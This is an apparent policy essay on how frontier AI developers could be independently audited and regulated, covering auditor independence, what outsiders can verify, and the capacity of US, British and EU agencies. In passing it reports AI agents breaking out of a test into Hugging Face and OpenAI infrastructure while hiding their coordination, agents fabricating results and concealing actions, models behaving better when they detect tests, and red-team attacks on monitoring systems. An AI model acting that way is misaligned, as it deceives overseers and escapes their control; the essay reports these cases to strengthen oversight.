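In aircraft certification, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. The FAA once appointed individual Boeing engineers, who reported directly to the agency. From 2009, Boeing selected the engineers, and they reported to managers in the company's own certification unit. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

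Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee's 2020 report described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew of this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees in that role, 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure.

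In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators also found signs of undue pressure and concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it properly. About 45 FAA staff were overseeing some 1,500 people in Boeing's certification unit. But in 2020, a committee advising the Transportation Secretary defended delegation and recommended improving it instead of ending it, partly because the FAA could not easily replace so much expertise.

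Independent engineers might also have missed the flaw, because two Boeing pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, as Boeing later admitted. But the conflict of interest has been hard to remove. A December 2020 law gave the FAA a say over each new appointment and penalized interference, yet in February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing could still retaliate against its certification staff, for instance when it set their salaries. Amodei's plan to put evaluators inside AI companies could create the same conflict, so the developer should have no say over the evaluators' pay, even if they work beside its engineers.

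### Four ways to hire AI auditors

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What discourages leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | Developer | Developer | Reputation, contract terms and conflict-of-interest rules |
| Common fund with assignment | The fund | All developers, by levy | A developer cannot dismiss the auditor |
| Public inspection of private auditors | Developer | Developer pays the auditor; a levy or taxes pay the inspectors | Re-checks, fines and loss of license |
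| Insurer with capital at risk | Insurer, which the developer chooses | Developer, through its premium | The insurer pays claims |

Developers could keep the right to choose their evaluators but accept limits on it. More than 200 researchers and evaluators asked companies in a September 2026 letter to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. They also asked companies to use evaluators who control what they write. Several groups are harder to silence than one, although all of them may want to be invited back. A long contract that the developer could not cancel would also help an evaluator stay independent. Accenture's independence from Anthropic depends partly on how easily Anthropic can end their agreement.

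According to Mondaq, auditors on California's register may not assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Auditors also need a waiting period before they join a developer they have evaluated, because an evaluator who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient, whoever pays their current salary.

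With a common fund, an auditor's next contract would no longer depend on money from the developer it audits. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool the money, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would also have the fund choose the assessors. That matters just as much, because a strict auditor could lose clients as easily as it does now if developers paid into a fund but still picked their own auditors.

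Assignments could last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex audits, where a new auditor needs time to learn the client's books. A frontier developer's systems are surely at least as hard to learn. The fund would also have to match skills to the work, since a purely random draw might assign biologists to test a model's hacking ability.

The industry's money could still influence the fund. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry, with its early tests developed in consultation with the companies. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* objects that this would give the companies power over the body's budget and tests. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would prevent a company from withholding its share after a bad report, but it would not settle who writes the tests.

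Public inspection would be a smaller change, because developers could keep their current auditors. An agency would repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests and publish serious discrepancies. In Gujarat, the engineers usually returned within a couple of weeks and measured the same pollutants at the same spot. Inspectors could re-test an AI model in a similar way if the developer kept the exact version that the auditor tested. Judgments, such as whether a safeguard is good enough, would be harder to re-check. Auditors may also see only part of what a developer does.

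Weil, a law professor affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI, would replace hired verifiers with insurers. In 1894, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because they lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. He thinks this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, which is less true of frontier AI. An insurer could employ the same experts as a hired verifier, or contract the work out, but it would have to pay the claims resulting from their mistakes. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent, but would not have to judge models itself.

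This is a good answer for losses an insurer can pay. Suppose an insurer with $2 billion in capital covers a developer whose model has one chance in 1,000 of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, but the insurer's own expected loss is at most $2 million. Weil concedes that for such extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would keep public oversight of those risks, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. He also argues that the same precautions, such as containing agents during tests, reduce both ordinary and extreme risks. That is true of the Hugging Face breach, but less obviously true of a model that helps someone design a virus.

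CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers often cannot tell which models a client uses or whether its claimed controls exist. Compulsory insurance might therefore increase demand for good auditors rather than replace them.

For catastrophic risks, a compulsory fund that assigns auditors, with public re-checks of their work, seems the most promising of these arrangements. It comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, but it would need enough auditors to assign.

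### Few experts and borrowed computing

Few people can audit a frontier developer, and the developers often hire them away (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Strict rules on independence would shrink the pool further. A rule that excluded anyone who had ever worked for a developer, for example, would shut out many of the people who know where to look for problems. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who founded an institute to promote audits, suggests mixed teams from accounting firms, security companies, safety non-profits and universities. Such a team would depend less on former employees of the company it was auditing.

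Evaluators need computing power as well. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, and a contractor from another research group investigated the agents' behavior (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the inquiry used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as the agents. Using a competitor's model would have avoided that dependence, but OpenAI might have refused to let it read confidential records.

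A common fund could afford the computing. Fifty inquiries of that size would cost $20 million a year, a tenth of what Anthropic has agreed to pay Accenture annually. Money would not remove the dependence entirely, because a developer that keeps its model on its own servers controls access to it. The law could require developers to grant that access. Kahn notes that the EU's Code of Practice already calls for developers of the riskiest models to let external evaluators test them free of charge.

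Access also makes small evaluators targets for theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers stole a METR access key in 2026 and spent three weeks using credits worth about $600,000. METR found no sign that the attackers had reached sensitive information. Developers can fairly ask evaluators for better security before opening their most confidential systems, and a small non-profit may need outside money to provide it. Taking that money from the developer under audit would create another conflict of interest.

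## What outsiders can verify about frontier AI development

An auditor whom the developer neither chooses nor pays can still reach the wrong conclusion, because the developer may withhold evidence or because nobody may yet know how to measure what the auditor has to judge. A law can require the developer to open its records, but that doesn't make the available tests more reliable.

### Claims that leave records

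Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because training a large model leaves physical and financial traces. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the run would draw about as much power as 35,000 American homes. An auditor can compare a developer's log of training runs with its electricity and cloud-computing bills.

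The bills show how much computing took place but not what it was for. A developer with a million chips could fit that training run into 3 percent of its capacity and record it as something else. To rule this out, an auditor would need an account of all the developer's computing, including work labeled as unrelated to training.

Test results are harder to check because the developer decides which version of a model to test, how thoroughly to test it, and which results to publish. An auditor can repeat a test if it can query the same version with the filters switched off. Outsiders already do some of this work; for example, the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026.

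A developer can also report its evidence honestly and draw too strong a conclusion from it. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that AI would automate its research. METR (2026) judged in May that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the small sample and to how the company had framed the questions.

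To check safeguards, auditors need permission to attack them and logs of when they were running. Even developers don't always know when their safeguards were running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity writer, mentions an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that screen requests and answers. Anthropic disclosed the gap but had not noticed it earlier.

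Outsiders have also found faults that developers missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported similar results from three weeks of work with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, on OpenAI's monitoring. These tests can prove that a safeguard has a vulnerability, but three weeks without a successful attack would be much weaker evidence that it has none.

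A thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place, so a developer might sincerely report that nobody has stolen its weights and be wrong. OpenAI's agents moved through several systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face, and nobody realized what they were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They also gained access to a cluster of computers inside OpenAI. An auditor can check who has access to the weights and hire hackers to try to steal them, but the developer cannot publish all the details without helping real thieves.

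Outsiders usually know least about models that a developer uses internally but has not released. Academics and customers can test a model once it is on sale, but only the developer can test an internal one. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three such models at Anthropic, all of which had finished training between July and October 2026. To find out what a company does with these models, an auditor needs records of what its agents did and how much they cost, and interviews with the people who used them.

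Staff may misjudge how much the models help. Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, whereas METR estimated that the company as a whole was progressing about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be roughly right if people finished their own tasks much faster but still had to wait for experiments. But an auditor who relied on the staff's figure alone would be badly misled about the company's overall progress.

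### Behavior when nobody is testing

A regulator would also want to know whether a model behaves well outside tests. Even full access to the company may not be enough to verify this, because models may detect that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would.

*Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses a "Volkswagen problem" in evaluations. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI developer could cheat similarly by giving evaluators a more cautious version of its model. A model might also learn to behave differently in tests without the developer intending it, and then the developer's own tests would mislead the developer too.

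Suppose experts believe there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A harmless model always passes their test, and a dangerous one recognizes the test and passes 90 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 10 percent to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.90), or about 9 percent, so the experts have learned almost nothing. If a dangerous model recognized the test only 10 percent of the time, a pass would reduce the chance to about 1 percent.

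Running more tests helps only if each one has an independent chance of catching a dangerous model. If such a model had a 90 percent chance of recognizing each test, independently of the others, it would pass 50 in a row only about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). But if the same clue reveals every test, passing 50 is no stronger evidence of safety than passing one. Evaluators cannot easily tell which case applies, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

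Records of ordinary use avoid part of this problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents fabricated results, and some tried to hide what they had done. Such records can reveal common misconduct, though agents may become better at hiding it. The records cannot show what a model would do in a situation that has not yet arisen, such as a realistic chance to escape its developer's control.

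Evaluators can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. This sometimes exposes a plan to cheat, but *Beyond Training* notes that the written reasoning can look legitimate without reflecting how the model reached its answer. A company can also hide the reasoning from outsiders, or train a model in a way that makes the reasoning harder to follow.

Earlier regulators had easier things to measure. An audit of a fertility clinic doesn't change whether a birth produced twins, and the hospital has its own record of it. A pill doesn't change because it is being tested, and researchers can give it to randomly chosen patients and compare them with the rest. A reactor doesn't run better because inspectors are in the building, although its crew might work better. An AI model, like the crew, might behave better when it is being tested. INPO's inspectors had an advantage with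 crews because they could study two weeks' worth of plant data before they arrived.

Drug regulation offers a remedy for the selective reporting of tests. Developers could register each important safety test, and what would count as a failure, before running it. Outsiders would then notice if a result never appeared. This would stop a company from hiding a bad result, but a model could still recognize that it was being tested.

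### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at the lower levels mostly trust what the company tells them, while those at the highest level assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. In the table, each level includes the access given at the levels below it, and the last column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

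| Level | Duration | Main access | Confidence | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Limited: no glaring problem in one system, if the company's statements are true | Already |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, interviews across the company | Moderate: direct evidence about the areas the auditors sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
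| AAL-3 | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The inner workings of every model; authority to examine any system or decision | High: would catch most concealment | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections | Very high, even against deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

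The levels differ in how thoroughly auditors would check a claim such as a developer's assurance that it has trained no secret models. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's word. An AAL-2 auditor sees some computing records but assumes that the company has not hidden others. At AAL-3, auditors account for all of the company's computing and would probably notice a large training run missing from its log. At AAL-4, they also check that nobody has tampered with the chips or the records, and several independent teams repeat the work.

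Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think AAL-4 may be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China, since neither country would rely on the other's goodwill. Even AAL-4 could miss a completely new method of evasion or chips compromised before delivery.

The cost estimates for these audits are very uncertain: $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Anthropic has agreed to pay Accenture about $200 million a year, so leading developers could afford much more. The higher levels are out of reach mainly because the tools for them are unfinished.

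By December 2026, AAL-1 audits were clearly feasible, and METR had done work at Anthropic that resembled an AAL-2 audit in length and in its use of internal records and interviews. But that work addressed only one question and did not cover the company's safety practices more broadly, as a full AAL-2 audit does. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This is a step toward AAL-3, which would require authority to examine anything in the company.

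### METR at Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research (two years of progress in one year), and it invited METR to examine the question. METR worked for about 11 weeks to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and spending, internal surveys, and counts of the code that staff and agents wrote. It also interviewed about 15 employees, though the agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of this access and its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases, Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to share even with METR.

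The evaluators' best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is a combined measure of the models' test scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Without the latest internal models, this estimate was about 1.7, so anyone looking only at released models would have seen a smaller acceleration.

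METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. That figure is much harder for outsiders to assess because most of the reasoning behind it is missing from the public version.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's only protection was the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and that METR found it persuasive, but they cannot judge it for themselves.

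Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good argument against publishing the details, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the risk that METR was measuring, but a weaker one against showing them to a regulator required to keep them secret.

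Some assessments require less secrecy. METR said in its earlier report on agents inside four companies that, with a few stated exceptions, the redactions omitted nothing important to the report's conclusions. An account of how an agent misbehaved is probably less useful to a competitor than an account of how to speed up research.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also called a speed-up of more than twofold "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

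METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The sentence in the public report was consistent with the company's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. METR could find this out only because Anthropic had shown it the private version.

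Better access would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in August. METR's later estimate had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR also changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. In a shorter assessment, it might have reached a different conclusion with just as much confidence.

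### METR at OpenAI

Limits on access did more to hamper the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI invited the three investigators in for two days in late July and asked them back twice, for a total of six days. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI also restricted their detailed investigation to the week of the attack, although the incident lasted two months. According to The Indian Express, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said the team did not understand how the agents had organized themselves until its last day at OpenAI.

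OpenAI eventually supplied more than 1,000 very long transcripts. The investigators concluded that a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). They therefore used AI to do much of the reading, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that the AI analysis was very credulous and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. The agents' code words confused it further. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them but were "not confident" that they would have detected a lie.

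The investigation still produced a 91-page report with the most detailed account of how the agents coordinated. OpenAI had no legal duty to let outsiders investigate, but it did, and it supplied about $400,000 of computing credits and supported publication. It also published its own report, which covered the full two months in less depth. But Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the outside investigation arguably missed the most important part, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

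A law could have given the investigators more time, a wider scope and computing power that did not come from OpenAI. Shortly before it began the work, METR had also proposed that outside investigators be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. They could then put a model back into a similar situation and change one detail at a time to see what made it misbehave. Even with all this, investigators would still need AI to read most of the logs, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that it does so reliably.

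### Checks while a model is in use

METR mostly examined what happens inside a developer. *Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, examines what outsiders could check or control while a model is answering requests. It rates 20 measures for monitoring a model, verifying facts about it or enforcing limits on it. One of them, attestation, uses a protected part of a chip to produce a signed statement of which software is running. A customer or regulator could use the statement to confirm that a company was running the same model auditors had tested.

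Ansari rates 15 of the 20 measures as currently deployable, which means only that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology, not that the measure would satisfy a regulator. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, though a second person checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

The measures work much less well against a dishonest company. Ansari considers three levels of skill among companies that run AI models, which gives 60 combinations of company and measure. Protection was adequate in 11 of them, partial in 20 and inadequate in 29. No measure was adequate against a company with the resources of a state, because it could avoid the checks by running the model on its own computers. For a dishonest developer, 45 of the 60 combinations did not apply, because a developer can do the damage before anyone uses the model.

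The paper then rates how useful each measure would be under national regulation, agreements between countries, industry self-regulation, and rules set by cloud companies and online marketplaces. A measure can be a main lever, a support, irrelevant, or blocked because the setting lacks something the measure needs. The ratings reflect the products available in May 2026, so they could change as the technology improves.

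Self-regulation was rated weakest, partly because Ansari defines it narrowly, leaving out the trusted third party that three of the measures need. This definition would exclude a developer that hired an independent certifier and, in part, the White House accord. The low rating is therefore better evidence for having certifiers than against private arrangements in general.

Self-regulation has an advantage when companies' systems differ. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all filter what models produce, but in different ways, and Ansari warns that a single legal rule could not apply uniformly to all four. Under self-regulation, each company can write a rule that fits its own filter. Outsiders would then have four different rules to check, which makes an independent certifier even more useful.

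### What a law could open up

The table separates what legislators could require from what would remain uncertain even if a developer cooperated fully.

| Claim | What a law could require | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used | Records from developers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers | Little, apart from how to count reused work |
| Test results | Registration in advance; access to the exact model and the transcripts | Whether a better test would have found more |
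| Safeguards | Permission to attack them; logs of when they were running | Whether an untried attack would succeed |
| Security of weights | Inspections and simulated thefts | Whether an undetected thief already has a copy |
| Internal use | Disclosure of unreleased models; access to staff and logs | How much AI speeds up research |
| Behavior outside tests | Records of real use; permission to rerun incidents | What a model would do in a new situation |

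Companies can keep evidence confidential from the public and still show it to officials. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary of each audit and sending the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's unredacted report on Anthropic, by subpoena if necessary. Officials could then check whether the confidential evidence supports the public conclusion, if they employed people who could understand it.

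Developers can already agree to terms like these voluntarily. The METR team now working inside Anthropic can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of a model's design. Anthropic had much broader power over the November assessment. A law could extend such terms to developers that have not volunteered and stop any developer from withdrawing access after a critical report.

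Wider access increases the risk of theft, because each additional person who can see a developer's secrets could leak them. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on monitored computers at the developer's offices. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried a method that protects both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets during an evaluation, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

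In the game between two developers, this kind of access would make it much easier to detect a skipped test or a missing safeguard, but it would do little to detect a dangerous tendency that the developer cannot find. Legislators can therefore more easily ask for proof that a developer took certain steps than for proof that its model is safe. Responsible Care's certificates also confirmed that companies followed procedures, yet they had no discernible effect on pollution. An AI law would be less likely to repeat that failure if it also required developers to report results that outsiders can already measure, such as how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary use.

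## Whether governments can do the job

A law could give officials access to a developer's models and records, but the officials would still have to understand what they found and be free to act on it. Opponents of public regulation say that governments know too little and move too slowly, and that politicians or the companies would soon control any regulatory agency. Three public bodies already test or oversee frontier models, and their work provides some evidence about these objections.

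### Money, staff and powers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Trump administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act.

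| | CAISI (United States) | AISI (Britain) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | About £66 million a year, with another £120 million promised in October 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISI's | 145, including 34 on compliance and 38 on AI safety |
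| Can it demand information? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it restrict a model or fine its developer? | No | No | Yes |

Mint's *AI oversight* gives the British budget, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the staff comparison, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the European staff numbers.

CAISI's annual appropriation is roughly what a leading developer spends in a day. A company in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, an average of at least $9 million a day. Anthropic's contract with Accenture is worth 20 times CAISI's appropriation.

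Pay is harder to fix than budgets. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more elsewhere, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The ordinary federal pay scale ends just under $200,000 a year, about a fifth of Thomas's estimate for a very good AI engineer. Kratsios suggested short "tours of duty" for the experts CAISI needs.

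Fixed salaries slow hiring in Brussels too. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimates that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. About 35 do it now, and the Commission has asked for 38 more. For comparison, INPO used to send about 20 people to inspect a single nuclear site.

Even so, small public teams have found faults that developers missed. In September 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with discovering two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In 2026 OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found. As Transformer points out, neither report listed any from CAISI, though CAISI may have passed on some findings privately.

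The AI Office has the strongest powers, but so far it has mostly requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes its first formal requests, sent on August 29, 2026, 27 days after it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Some concerned security, outside testing and monitoring, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

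Developers must also report serious incidents to the office. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

Lack of money is a poor argument against public regulation, because the shortage would cost little to fix. Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million a year, half of what Anthropic will pay Accenture. A bill he sponsored would provide $20 million, and he proposed an amendment raising that to $100 million but withdrew it. Britain built a respected institute, AISI, on a budget of roughly $100 million a year, but AISI depends on developers to give it access and cannot make them act on what it finds.

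### How far the law lags behind the models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

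National governments in the EU have also been late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be its point of contact. American states have moved faster. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, and New York's RAISE Act will have taken nearly two years.

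Developers work on a shorter cycle than regulators. OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 in June 2026, had GPT-6 Astra on the market by early September, and planned to launch Astra 6.1 in October. For a year, the EU had rules for these models but could not impose fines. A developer releasing one model every two months would release six in that time.

This comparison makes the law look slower than it is, because a legislature does not have to pass a new law for every model. The EU requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks from each powerful new model they put on sale in Europe. Specific details, such as the number of operations above which a model counts as powerful, go out of date much sooner than this general requirement.

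Enforcement can also lag. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. In early November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report that draws on Bloomberg.

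Legislators can shorten these delays by putting only the goals in a statute and delegating the technical standards to an agency or a private standards body, which can revise them without another vote. But they give up some control, because few voters or lawmakers follow technical standards and companies' engineers often help write them. Delegation can also be slow. European standards bodies missed their deadlines under the AI Act, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

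Codes of practice can be quicker to produce. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose models in less than a year. Because signing is voluntary, the drafters have a reason to ask only for what most leading developers will accept. When a company refuses to sign, as Meta did, officials have to assess its own way of complying with the law, which takes more of a small staff's time.

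A law can also require a result, such as keeping serious risks low, and let developers choose the method. Such a duty lasts longer than a detailed rule, but developers may not know in advance what it requires. For example, the AI Act has exemptions for research, which may apply to OpenAI's agents because they broke out during an internal test. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. A detailed rule might have settled the question, but only if its drafters had foreseen agents that break out of tests.

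### How Washington has treated its own testers

The Trump administration has weakened CAISI without abolishing it. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job, reportedly because it learned that he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, stepped down about three months later, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office.

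Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that some people think this arrangement could bring CAISI more attention and money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings that the industry dislikes. They would have less reason to worry if CAISI still published its reports, because outsiders could then see what its testers found.

Industry leaders also seem to have influenced the executive order on reviewing new models. Trump was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, while the order he signed on June 2 gives it up to 30 (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government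 Review of AI Models*).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models it covers. A developer may then give officials access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

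Ten days later, the Commerce Department did something very similar to licensing. On June 12 it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and Anthropic shut off both for its customers. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

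The department lifted the controls on June 30. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic's commitments included working with the government on the release of future models and reporting malicious activity. OpenAI meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman accepted the case for extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

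These events are strong evidence that a government can act quickly, but they are much less reassuring about how it decides. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the ban, but Transformer reports that the outcome depended more on a struggle among officials and business leaders with influence over the president. The government had published no standard for Anthropic to meet, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was responding to the danger or to its dislike of the company, a dislike that may have contributed to Burns's removal. A statute with stated criteria and a right of appeal would make an arbitrary ban easier to challenge, though it would not remove politics from the decision.

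The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, may propose something more systematic. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which includes Vice President Vance. Its charter proposes studying whether developers should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its report must also cover the possible harm from excessive regulation. Representative Trahan objects that the plan lacks authority from Congress. A later president could therefore presumably drop it.

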